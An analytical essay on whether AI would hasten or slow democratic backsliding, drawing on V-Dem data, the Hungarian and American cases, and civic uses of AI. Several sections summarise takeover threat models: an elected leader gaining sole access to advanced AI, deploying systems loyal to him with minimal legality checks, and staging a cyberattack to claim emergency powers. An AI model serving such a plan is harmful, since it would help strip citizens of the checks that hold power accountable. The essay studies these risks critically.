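# Whether AI would speed up or slow down the erosion of democratic checks

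## What democratic checks are and how long it has taken to remove them

Democratic backsliding happens when an elected government gradually weakens the people and institutions that can stop or remove it. These democratic checks are the legislature, courts, auditors, civil service, voters, press and organised citizens. Unlike in a coup, the leader wins office fairly, then uses laws, appointments and budgets to loosen the limits on the office, usually presenting each step as a reform. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement. The executive is the head of government or state and the ministries and agencies that person directs. Elected leaders have taken several dozen democracies down illiberal or autocratic paths in the past twenty years, according to *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025).

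Removing democratic checks has mostly been slow. Some writers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cut the time from years to months by giving governments cheaper surveillance, propaganda and administration. Others expect AI to help journalists, investigators and opposition movements at least as much, and still others doubt that it would change the pace much. All three positions depend on assumptions about how checks are removed without AI: what a check can do to a government, which checks leaders attack first, and how long the process takes.

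### What each kind of check can do

*Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines a government as accountable when it has to justify what it does and may be penalized for it. The power to demand answers is separate from the power to impose a penalty, and few checks have both in equal measure.

Some checks on the executive come from other bodies within the state. A court can order the government to produce documents and can strike down a decree. A legislature can question ministers, open an inquiry and, in most systems, refuse the government money. Auditors and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against the state) mainly question the government rather than restrain it. Political scientists call this horizontal accountability because these institutions have roughly the same rank as the executive.

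Voters can impose the heaviest penalty, removal from office, but have very little power to demand answers between elections. This check is called vertical accountability. It works through parties as well as ballots, because a party that cares about its reputation has reasons to restrain its own leader.

Organised society, meaning the press, civic groups and citizens who take part in politics, can uncover and publish evidence of misconduct, but it cannot fine or dismiss anyone. Lührmann and colleagues call this diagonal accountability and stress that its success ultimately depends on the other checks. If a newspaper proves that a minister stole public money, little changes when the prosecutor owes the minister his job and the next election is three years away.

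The civil service does not fit this scheme neatly. Officials work for the executive, so they are not really its equals, but an official who refuses an unlawful order, or just asks for it in writing, can delay a government for weeks.

### The order in which leaders attack them

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, looked for a common sequence in 69 completed episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2021. They compared 31 indicators of the three kinds of accountability, two at a time. If one indicator was higher than the other for most of an episode, they inferred that it fell later. They added up the results to estimate a rough order in which the indicators fell.

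Bodies within the state, such as courts and legislatures, tend to weaken first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. This slightly surprised the researchers, because Juan Linz's 1978 study of democratic breakdown had suggested that civil liberties and the press would give way before courts and parliaments. Countries with long democratic experience fit Linz's pattern better, with the press and civic groups coming under attack earlier and the courts and legislature later. Since 1994, elected leaders have done most of the damage themselves, and bodies within the state have tended to weaken sooner than before.

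The finding calls for caution because 62 of the 69 episodes ended in the breakdown of democracy, so any contrast between the countries that recovered and those that did not rests on seven cases. The later version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), covers 63 episodes up to 2022 and again finds much the same order whether or not democracy survived. More important here, the method gives the order of events but not their timing. It collapses years in which nothing changed into a single state, because the same process can run quickly in one country and slowly in another.

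The checks that leaders attack first are not necessarily the ones they attack most often. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries in decline in 2025. Since their decline began, 32 had increased media censorship, 30 had increased repression of civic groups, and 19 had weakened legislative oversight of the executive. Leaders commonly put pressure on the press, and those who can also take over the courts and the legislature tend to do so early.

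In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, returned to power in May 2010 with 68 percent of the seats in parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. Carrier and Carothers recount that by the end of that year the government had placed loyalists in key institutions, cut back the Constitutional Court's powers of review, shrunk the legislature, ended funding for civil society groups and passed new restrictions on the media. Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011, which took effect in January 2012, and rewrote the electoral law at the end of 2011. Under that law, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in April 2014 with less than half of the vote.

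The government went after the court and appointments first and the rules of elections afterwards, which loosely fits the general order. But it attacked the press and civic groups in the same eight months as it attacked the Constitutional Court. The general order is an average over many countries, and a government with a large enough majority can weaken several checks at once.

Capture here means the point at which the executive controls the bodies meant to check it, so that voters can no longer realistically remove it. Hungary met only the first part of this definition. Orbán lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in office, and Péter Magyar, whose party Tisza won 71 percent of the seats, took office in May. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) describes the preceding four election cycles as autocratic capture, which seems right if the term refers to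 courts, media and agencies. Anyone who concluded in 2014 that voters could no longer remove Orbán would have been wrong, though it took voters another twelve years to show it.

Removing Orbán from office did not undo the damage either. Scheppele notes that entrenched officials can still block the new government, and cites research finding that 90 percent of the democracies that turned back from autocratic rule in the last thirty years slid again within five years. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, is more hopeful about the first months, seeing energy and conviction despite some stumbles. In June 2026, the new majority passed a constitutional amendment that limits prime ministers to eight years in office and applies retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). It did so with the same kind of supermajority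 that Fidesz had used in 2010.

### How fast democracies have declined

To compare countries, most researchers use data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to rate specific features of political life, such as whether the government harasses journalists or whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice.

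V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines many of these ratings into a score from 0 to 1. Its electoral component covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether citizens elect their officials, and freedom of expression and association. Its liberal component covers the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive, together with civil liberties and equality before the law. V-Dem calculates the electoral component by averaging two versions of it, one that adds the parts and one that multiplies them (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*). In the multiplied version, a very low score on any one part pulls down the total, so a country cannot fully make up for rigged elections with a free press.

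On this index, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. The 2025 drop of 24 percent is the largest one-year fall in American data going back to 1789. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. Most of the decline came from weaker legislative limits on the president. The score for those limits fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial limits fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

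Nord and colleagues compare this with other well-known cases. A fall of similar size took over four years in Hungary under Orbán, eight in Serbia under Aleksandar Vučić, and about ten in both India under Narendra Modi and Türkiye under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

How long the American decline took depends on where the count starts. V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said in an interview quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) that Donald Trump had done in "only one year" what took the others four to ten. However, the chart behind the claim starts the American episode in the election year 2024 and measures the decline from the 2023 score. By that count, the United States took two years, with most of the drop in the second, and Hungary took just over four. The American decline is still very fast, but it took about half as long as Hungary's, not a quarter.

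The pre-AI baseline also depends on which countries are compared. The chart shows five prominent cases but leaves out El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele's government produced a fall between 2019 and 2021 that the same report likens almost only to military coups. Erosion before AI therefore took years on average, but the pace varied widely, and some leaders did much of the damage within a year or two of getting a friendly legislature.

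A falling index score doesn't necessarily mean that a leader has captured the institutions that check his power. Seven months into Trump's second term, Carrier and Carothers judged the pace of erosion in the United States exceptional but the damage less severe than in most of the seven countries they compared it with. The administration had relied on executive orders, funding threats and defiance of court rulings. It had not rewritten the constitution or restructured the courts, as leaders did in Hungary and Ecuador. Such damage may be easier to reverse, but it may also be an early stage of something worse, and the index doesn't show which. In Türkiye, for example, Erdoğan spent years discrediting judges before he changed the constitution in 2010.

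### The dispute over the scores

V-Dem's experts reassess the index's election-specific indicators only in years with a national election, so the American score for 2025 carries over the ratings of the 2024 vote, which V-Dem considers free and fair. Those indicators weigh heavily in the electoral component, which limited how far the 2025 score could fall, whatever was happening to preparations for the next vote. The V-Dem Institute called the November 2026 midterms a "critical test" for this reason. The delay matters for anyone interested in capture because voters' ability to remove a government depends on the election stage.

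The other limit is that the scores depend on experts' judgement. Five to ten experts usually rate each item, and they disagree by close to a full point on a 0 to 4 scale. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are habitually harsh or lenient, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, think experts' standards may have changed. After years of headlines about dying democracies, experts might rate the same conduct more harshly than before, which would make the world seem to decline even if nothing had changed. Little and Meng therefore used measures that require little judgement. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Leaders evade term limits no more often than they used to. More journalists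 are in jail, but fewer are killed for their work. Little and Meng argue that if elected leaders across the world were escaping their checks, more of them would be winning elections, which has not happened.

The V-Dem team's reply has two parts, and the first is a set of tests. If experts had generally become more pessimistic, scores should have fallen almost everywhere, yet between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries showed a clear fall on the electoral index, while 11 showed a clear rise and more than 100 showed no clear change. More pessimistic experts should also have lowered their own earlier ratings. Knutsen and colleagues found that fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed any past score on the indicators in question from 2019 on, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism.

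The second part concerns the countable indicators, which take more judgement than their name suggests. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng use, two coders working on the same case agreed 83 percent of the time on average. The V-Dem team also thinks these indicators measure the wrong things, because a capable modern autocrat avoids stuffing ballot boxes and targets courts, broadcasters and civic groups, where there is less to count.

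That last argument is plausible but a little too convenient, since it treats missing evidence of decline as a sign of the autocrat's skill. But Little and Meng's measure is built mostly on election results, and losing office is the final event in the usual sequence, so the measure will show backsliding late. In Hungary the incumbent did eventually lose, but nobody in this dispute thinks the country was fine in the meantime, and Little and Meng name it as a real case of backsliding.

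Their dispute is about the global average, and only a narrower concern applies to the speed comparison. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on one country became stricter together, the model probably couldn't adjust for it. The United States in 2025 is a very strong candidate for this, because its small group of experts was living through a political crisis that filled the news every day. The tests by Knutsen and colleagues end before 2025, so they can't show whether it happened. But much of what the American experts were rating is on the public record, including the dismissal of inspectors general (the internal watchdogs of federal agencies) and the withholding of money that Congress had appropriated. The American decline therefore looks both real and quick, though the second decimal place of the score and the exact ratio to Hungary's decline deserve little trust.

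### State capacity, AI and what "faster" means

State capacity is a state's ability to collect information, apply rules, run programmes and enforce decisions across its territory. It is separate from control over the state. A leader can win every vote in parliament and still lack the clerks, records and police to enforce a new law in the provinces. A leader can also concentrate power without building capacity. Rafael Correa, who weakened Ecuador's legislature and courts after 2007, doubled the number of ministries in his cabinet over ten years. By contrast, under the Trump administration, more than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025, by one estimate. Writers on this subject disagree about whether AI could replace missing capacity or needs a good deal of it to work at all, as much as they disagree about the technology itself.

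Three government uses of AI are relevant here: surveillance, propaganda and administration. Surveillance means collecting and sorting information about people, for example by matching faces in camera footage or searching millions of messages for signs of a planned protest. Propaganda means producing political messages and aiming them at the people most likely to respond. Administration means the daily work of officials, which includes processing files, applying rules to cases, drafting orders and checking whether subordinates have complied. Surveillance mostly affects organised citizens, propaganda mostly affects voters, and administration affects the civil service, whose cooperation a leader without AI has to win or compel.

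The claims about AI concern the time from the first serious attack on a democratic check to capture. AI speeds up the erosion of democratic checks if it shortens that time, and slows it if it lengthens that time or prevents capture. In Hungary, the first serious attack came in 2010, and capture in the strict sense never happened. If a government used AI to purge a ministry in a week, but then lost the next scheduled election and left office, AI would not have brought it to capture any sooner.

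## The argument that AI would speed up capture

Writers who expect AI to speed up capture think that leaders' dependence on other people restrains them, and that AI would reduce this dependence. A president cannot personally read the files, draft the orders and search the houses. The people who do that work take time over it, ask questions and occasionally refuse.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who study the consequences of very advanced AI, gives the fullest version of this argument. Most of the paper is about seizing power with automated weapons, but one part covers elected leaders who remove checks from inside the system. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, makes a closely related argument about American presidents. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders add a short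 argument about bureaucracies, though they also expect AI to help outsiders. Voelsen and Schade (2026), in *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie*, write for a German policy institute about how AI threatens to promote digital authoritarianism.

No one author sets the argument out in exactly this form, but put together it runs as follows:

1. A leader needs many people's cooperation to capture a state.
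2. Those people can refuse, delay or leak.
3. States hold legal powers that they leave unused because they lack the staff.
4. AI supplies labour that does not refuse, and lets a leader watch the people who still can.
5. Courts, legislatures and elections go on working at their old speed.
6. **Thus:** a leader with AI would reach capture sooner than a leader without it.

### Why rulers depend on other people

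Forethought argues that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out decisions, and a broad workforce produces the wealth. Each group can withhold its contribution, and Forethought counts people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders among the crucial checks on power throughout history.

In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order the same evening. The refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours. Their larger effect was to alert the whole country that something was badly wrong, and within ten months Nixon had left office. Software that dismissed the prosecutor on command would have saved Nixon little time, but it would have spared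 him a lot of public attention.

Rozenshtein, a former junior lawyer in the Justice Department, puts more weight on ordinary friction. An American president nominally directs nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies. Career officials can deliberately stall or misread guidance, but often they just don't know what the president wants. He argues that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical rather than constitutional. This widens the argument, because a tool that only carried instructions down the hierarchy and reported back would strengthen a president even if no official meant to resist. It also slightly weakens the link to democratic erosion, because the same friction frustrates presidents who have no wish to control the courts or the press.

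Rulers depend on citizens as well as staff. Forethought compares AI with oil. Governments that rely on resource revenue rather than taxes often become less accountable to their citizens. Similarly, if a state could raise most of its money by taxing AI companies, its leader would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. A general strike would also lose much of its force once machines could do the strikers' jobs. Both effects require AI to have taken over a large part of the economy, so they have little bearing on whether a leader elected next year could move faster than Orbán did.

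### Powers that governments leave unused

Most governments have far more legal power over their citizens than they use. Forethought worries that cheap AI labour would let a leader use that power in full, by enforcing the law selectively against opponents and expanding surveillance.

Rozenshtein makes a different argument, about what he calls perfect enforcement. American law contains thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so prosecutors and agencies have to choose their cases. Legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor breaches. In *Heckler v. Chaney* and similar cases, the Supreme Court treated decisions not to enforce as largely beyond review, because agencies must ration their resources. AI would remove that need. He imagines a president ordering a single system that identifies every person who has overstayed a visa and automatically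 generates an enforcement action against each one. Courts might even approve, since a system that treats identical violations identically looks fairer than one that relies on varying human judgements.

These two accounts are less compatible than they seem. Leaders who enforced every rule against everyone would hit their own supporters and quite possibly lose the next election. It would be more useful for capture to search the tax returns, building permits and campaign filings of a few hundred judges, editors and donors until a violation turns up, and AI would make that search very cheap. But the legal cover that Rozenshtein describes comes from enforcing rules consistently, and a leader who goes after only opponents gives it up.

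His visa example also relies on immigration officers who "blindly execute" the system's directives. Those officers can refuse, or there may be too few of them. AI is good at finding violations, which is paperwork, but officers still have to make the arrests.

Emergency powers are a more direct route to capture. More than 40 declared national emergencies remain in force in the United States, and American courts usually defer to a president who invokes one. Rozenshtein expects AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks to cause new emergencies regularly. In his example, the crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring of network traffic and bank transfers stays in place for use in the next one.

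### Labour that does not refuse

A minister who wants 5,000 caseworkers to start turning down applications from a disfavoured group has to issue guidance, retrain people, replace those who resist, and risk someone leaking the guidance to a reporter. If a model handles the cases, someone edits its instructions and the change applies to every file the next morning. Schneier and Sanders argue more generally that automation gives those at the top more control over what happens lower down, and that changing a model's instructions is trivial compared with steering a civil service.

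The real example Schneier and Sanders give is milder. Over the past five years, Ohio has used AI to revise its whole administrative code, deleting millions of words of outdated or redundant text. They note that the same method could remove rules that protect a particular class of people. It could, but Ohio's five years of work also show that reform can be slow even when software can read a legal code in an afternoon.

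Besides replacing officials, a leader could use AI to watch them. In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation by email, and its Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. A later email asked staff to list what they had done that week, and AI helped assess whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein argues that the same software could scan every memo and chat message for dissent. He adds that Meta couldn't have prevented this because Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta publishes the files and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without permission.

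He then goes further and describes a model, trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts, that checks every draft in government against the president's likely wishes. Presidents can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 issues and leave the rest to officials. With such a model, a president could have an "opinion" on wetland permits and organic labelling without having thought about either. Evidence is needed on whether monitoring and replacement work on real officials, and Rozenshtein's email example shows only that an administration tried monitoring.

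Forethought says that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because developers and the public will press for systems that follow the law. But it fears that this pressure will fail for three reasons: leaders want obedient systems and already have the authority to push for them, nobody knows quite how to specify what a model should do when authorities disagree about the law, and a war or a pandemic would cut scrutiny short. Forethought worries most about loyal systems in the military and, within the civilian government, in institutions that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

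In the illustration, a popular president orders AI systems into the whole executive branch. The systems are instructed to put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. The press protests and officials resign, but the judiciary, under pressure from the president, lets the plan proceed. The courts therefore have to yield before the loyal workforce exists. This sequence is plausible enough, since leaders often go after courts early, but it means that AI speeds up what follows the first big victory over a check rather than bringing it about.

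### Checks that work at their old speed

Rozenshtein argues that AI would give the executive an advantage because the courts and the legislature wouldn't speed up as much. A president can act before Congress reacts, classify the details, and count on judges to defer when the government cites national security. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI used in secret programmes, because outsiders can't see the classified system and couldn't explain its decisions if they did.

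His main example is a cyberattack at 3:47 in the morning. American software detects it within 30 milliseconds, picks a response in under a second and disables foreign military networks within three minutes. The president finds out at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later that day. The example shows oversight coming too late, but it is an odd illustration of one person gathering power, because the president had no part in the decision. Domestic backsliding rarely happens this fast, since a law that weakens a court still has to pass and officials dismissed in a purge can still sue.

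### What present tools can do, and what would need better AI

Rozenshtein says his argument depends only on today's AI tools or those of the next few years. Much of what he lists was already in use when he spoke in October 2025. Clearview AI, whose face-matching service American police use, held more than 60 billion images. With Project Maven, the military's video-analysis programme, 20 people did work that had taken 2,000. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traced six systems that governments have deployed, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, it found that administrative records were used for law enforcement and political punishment, and that staff ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge. The study selected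 systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so it shows that such tools exist and lend themselves to abuse. It doesn't measure whether they brought any government closer to capture.

The tools for mass propaganda exist as well, but *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* distinguishes AI that manipulates information while the underlying balance of power stays the same from AI that shifts that balance. Researchers classified about 20 percent of the accounts in seven sets of posts on X from 2018 to 2021 as bots, and about 43 percent during the 2020 American election, yet democratic institutions survived. For a leader with present tools, most of the claimed gain in speed therefore comes from surveillance and tighter control of officials.

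Forethought's version requires much more. AI must surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion, public administration and hacking, and run in millions of copies. In addition, either governments must fill key institutions with such systems and make them loyal to one person, or a few people must have exclusive access to the best systems. In the scenario for an elected leader, a head of state cites national security to move all advanced AI development into a new agency, and gains sole access to the agency's AI workforce. His party uses precisely targeted messages to win by landslides. He uses the AI to watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature without serious opposition.

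The April 2025 paper described these abilities as far beyond the AI of the day. By late 2026 the gap has narrowed unevenly, most of all in hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's toughest simulated company network in every completed run, though with safeguards off and no defenders on duty. In forecasting, which is at least a part of strategy, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professionals. No existing AI workforce could replace a whole ministry, let alone a police force.

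Sole access is even further off. No head of state is known to have AI that is much better than everyone else's. Several companies still compete at the frontier, and the best open-weight models are months behind theirs. But in 2025 Forethought expected the number of leading AI projects to shrink, because of rising costs or because a government might merge them. The leading companies also keep stronger models in-house than they sell, and Forethought warns that a lead of months could become enormous once AI speeds up its own development.

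### How one lost check could make the next easier to remove

Backsliding might also accelerate. Suppose a government starts scanning its officials' messages. Officials stop leaking, so reporters have less to publish and a parliamentary committee has fewer documents to demand. With less scrutiny, the government can extend the scanning to prosecutors. Frightened prosecutors drop cases against ministers, so the courts can't rule on them. Voters have heard little of this by the next election.

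Rozenshtein argues that "each mechanism reinforces the others." He puts control over officials first because a president who has it can use emergency powers in every agency at once and coordinate what the agencies tell the public. Forethought adds that a leader with superior AI could ask it how to get loyal systems adopted, and each loyal system would then leave fewer people able to object to the next.

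The loop is much older than AI. In Hungary, Fidesz used its first two-thirds majority to write the electoral law that helped it win a second. The claim therefore has to be that AI speeds up the loop, and nobody has shown this. Sato and colleagues can't settle the question because they studied the order in which checks fell, not the timing. The loop can also run in reverse. An attack on one check can alert the others, as it did under Nixon, and Orbán lost power in 2026 despite sixteen years of accumulated advantage.

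In Nepali Times' *Can democracy survive AI?*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that the internet once favoured open societies, but that AI favours whoever holds the most data and may in time make closed political systems more stable than open ones. He expects both very open and very closed societies to become more fragile first. If he is right about the later stage, AI would make capture harder to reverse, though not necessarily faster.

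### Where "years to months" comes from

None of these writers gives a figure for how much sooner capture would come. Von Knebel (2026) writes in *Tearing at the Seams?* of "accelerating" a democratic decline that is already visible, but does not say by how much.

Similar-sounding figures describe something other than capture. Forethought says that a single AI project could contribute more thinking to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and imagines a company "inventing years of new technology in months", but both claims are about research. The political scientist David Altman describes a scenario closer to politics in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*. An AI drafts a citizens' initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants, finds sympathetic voters and organises the collection of signatures, doing in days what used to take activists years. The case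 is invented, however, and it ends when the proposal qualifies for the ballot, before any vote.

The claim that AI would shorten capture from "years to months" is therefore a guess. It assumes that capture would speed up as much as individual tasks do, which would be true only if capture consisted almost entirely of tasks that AI can do. Checking this requires going through the steps of capture one at a time.

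### What the conclusion depends on

The argument does not depend on the premise about unused legal powers, because a leader whose government already enforced every law to the limit could still gain from obedient staff. It also holds if AI does not replace officials, provided that watching them is enough to make them comply. With present tools, the argument depends mostly on AI's ability to watch officials.

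The argument depends on the claim that capture takes time mainly because people are reluctant or badly coordinated. Fidesz, with its large majority, carried out most of its programme against the courts and the press within about two years, and reluctant officials don't seem to have slowed it much. A leader in that position has less to gain from AI than one with a narrow majority and a hostile civil service, such as an American president facing a divided Congress.

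The argument depends just as much on the premise that courts, legislatures and elections keep their old speed. Slow courts give a leader time to act before anyone can object, but a leader who needs a bigger majority, or has to wait for judges to retire, faces the same slow calendar. Capture as defined here also includes the voters, and AI doesn't bring the next election forward. For capture to take months, rather than just happen somewhat sooner, a leader would have to bypass that calendar, for instance through emergency powers, or have an overwhelming advantage of the kind Forethought describes.

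That advantage depends on other people not having the same AI. Forethought concedes that if such AI were available to everyone, rival groups could hold one another back, and a handful of people would still struggle to seize a state.

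## The argument that AI would slow capture down

Newspapers, opposition parties and civic groups can already subscribe to many of the models that ministries use, or run open-weight models on their own machines. Writers who expect AI to slow capture accept that governments need labour, but point out that the people who check governments need it too and usually have far less of it.

The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a favourable scenario in which cheap knowledge shifts power from politicians to citizens. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, survey civic and government projects for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Schneier and Sanders give examples from four countries in *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* (Schneier on Security, 2025). All of them also fear AI-enabled repression, and Page's second scenario has an AI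 agent watching every citizen. The hopeful half of their case, with some help from investigative journalists, comes to this:

1. The people who check governments, inside the state and outside it, fall short mainly because there are too few of them.
2. AI makes much of their work cheap: reading records, comparing statements, verifying images, translating, and drafting complaints and lawsuits.
3. Many groups can do this work at once, so a government has no centre to shut down.
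4. A government has to keep its abuses hidden everywhere, while a single disclosure can expose them.
5. A government that runs on software leaves records of its orders.
6. **Thus:** a leader would reach capture later than without AI, or never.

### Too few people to do the checking

Schneier and Sanders say that people could have competently done everything AI did in their examples, but there weren't enough of them. Since 2023, CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, has collected every public statement by the state's elected officials, along with their votes, bills and campaign contributions. Its AI Tip Sheets search this material for oddities, such as a legislator who changes position around the time of a large donation, and pass them to reporters. A reporter could do that by hand for one legislator, but would struggle to do it for all 120.

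Page also expects citizens to ask an AI agent whether a politician's claim fits the evidence and matches what the same politician said last year. Politicians who expect an instant challenge would have less reason to make dubious claims. AI could also monitor how they spend public money. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

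Page also cites an experiment in which about 3,000 participants knew more about political questions after using AI to research them. They gained about as much as people do from an ordinary internet search, so the experiment supports the claim that AI can inform voters, but not that it informs them better than search does.

Investigative journalists expect AI to help because they have too much to read. CNTI's *AI applications in investigative journalism* recounts that the Panama Papers, a leak of millions of documents about offshore companies, took more than a year to work through. GIJN, a global network of investigative journalists, surveyed people after a conference event and found that they wanted AI to "expand investigative capacity". They asked how to search large troves of documents, connect separate datasets and sort leaks without exposing them to outside companies. ICIJ (2026), the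 consortium behind the Panama Papers, credits its machine-learning tools with adding "depth and efficiency" to its work.

### Scrutiny without a centre

A government can raid a newspaper more easily than it can raid everyone who has a copy of a public video. Eliot Higgins founded Bellingcat, which specialises in open-source investigation, the practice of establishing facts from publicly available material. He wants to teach ordinary citizens its open methods, which he contrasts with the secrecy of state intelligence. If police close one group's office, another group abroad can repeat the analysis.

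George and Klaus describe several such efforts, including an Amnesty International toolkit that helps activists find signs of unlawful surveillance or digital attacks. They also quote the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who thinks AI could be crucial in "leveling the playing field for democratic actors against more resource-rich adversaries." Small models that run offline would let activists keep working where a government restricts access.

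George and Klaus themselves, however, call the field fragmented and "boutique", with many projects at an early stage. Governments and technology companies tend to achieve larger and quicker effects than civic groups because they have more money and expertise. Even if many small groups are difficult to suppress, together they may accomplish less than one well-funded ministry.

The AI tools that citizens use to check a government may also have a central point of control. *Building Political Superintelligence*, from political scientist Andy Hall's newsletter Free Systems, proposes giving each citizen an AI delegate that would follow council meetings and track what representatives do between elections. Hall acknowledges the obstacles. When he tested AI on shareholder votes, small changes in a proposal's wording could flip its recommendation. More seriously, the company that makes the model controls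 the delegate and can change its behaviour at any time. Page's favourable scenario likewise requires competition and transparency to stop companies from biasing the answers. A government that could pressure three or four AI companies wouldn't need to raid thousands of activists.

### Why secrets are hard to keep

After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russia released large numbers of falsified images. Higgins says in IEEE Spectrum's *Bellingcat Crowdsources Spycraft, Scales Up Sleuthing* that Bellingcat could check all of them with open-source methods. A forger has to match the shadows, the weather and everyone else's photographs of the same place, so an investigator needs to find only one mismatch to expose a fake.

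A secret that many people know can be exposed by any one of them. Suppose 50 officials know of an illegal order, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet that year is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. If AI makes it easier to leak safely, or to find the traces that each official leaves, the order is less likely to stay secret.

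But a leader who replaces officials with software also reduces the number of people who know the secret. With five officials instead of 50, the chance that it stays secret for the year is about 90 percent. To bring that back down to 36 percent, each official's chance of revealing it would have to rise from 2 percent to about 18 percent. Real officials also don't act independently, since one public prosecution can silence all of them. The asymmetry helps watchdogs most when wrongdoing requires many people, and the argument for faster capture is that AI would reduce the number required.

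A disclosure also has to convince people. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* warns that video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2 make fabricated scenes harder to tell from real ones. This lets a government dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A single clip is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, but investigators can still make a strong case by showing that several recordings agree. Bellingcat did this to confirm what happened when US immigration agents shot Alex Pretti, a case Higgins discusses in Prospect's *Playing whack a mole with disinformation is always going to fail*.

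A larger problem is that much backsliding happens openly. Fidesz passed its constitution and electoral law in public. AI could have helped a small newsroom explain those laws overnight, but there was no hidden fact to uncover that would have stopped them.

### The records that automated government leaves

In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, libraries and community projects. Justin Fox, a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, had given ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants. He asked it whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no.

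The public knows this because three scholarly associations sued. ACLS (2026), one of the three, reports that they obtained the exact prompt, ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, internal emails, a text message and video testimony from the officials involved. An official who skims a thousand files and decides without AI leaves a much smaller record.

In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional (Collins 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). Among other examples, she noted that officials using ChatGPT had labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", which prevents a leader who governs through software from using the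 obvious excuse that the software was to blame.

The case shows that an automated decision can leave very useful evidence. But the plaintiffs also relied on ordinary emails and testimony, and they had a court that could make the government produce both. Without the lawsuit, Fox's prompt might have stayed in a spreadsheet that nobody outside the government saw.

Whether such evidence survives depends on the law. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* told US agencies that using AI does not in itself create federal records. Prompts probably count as records if staff save them in an agency system and share them or use them for official business. A log kept only in the AI tool does not automatically count, and some tools let users switch logging off. Agencies mostly decide what is a record, and they may destroy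 an "intermediary" record once the document it led to exists.

Fox's spreadsheet would probably qualify, because officials relied on it. If an official rewrites a prompt ten times until it produces the names they want, the rules are much less likely to protect the earlier attempts, even though those would be the best evidence of intent. A lawsuit can create a separate duty to preserve them, but only if someone sues before they disappear.

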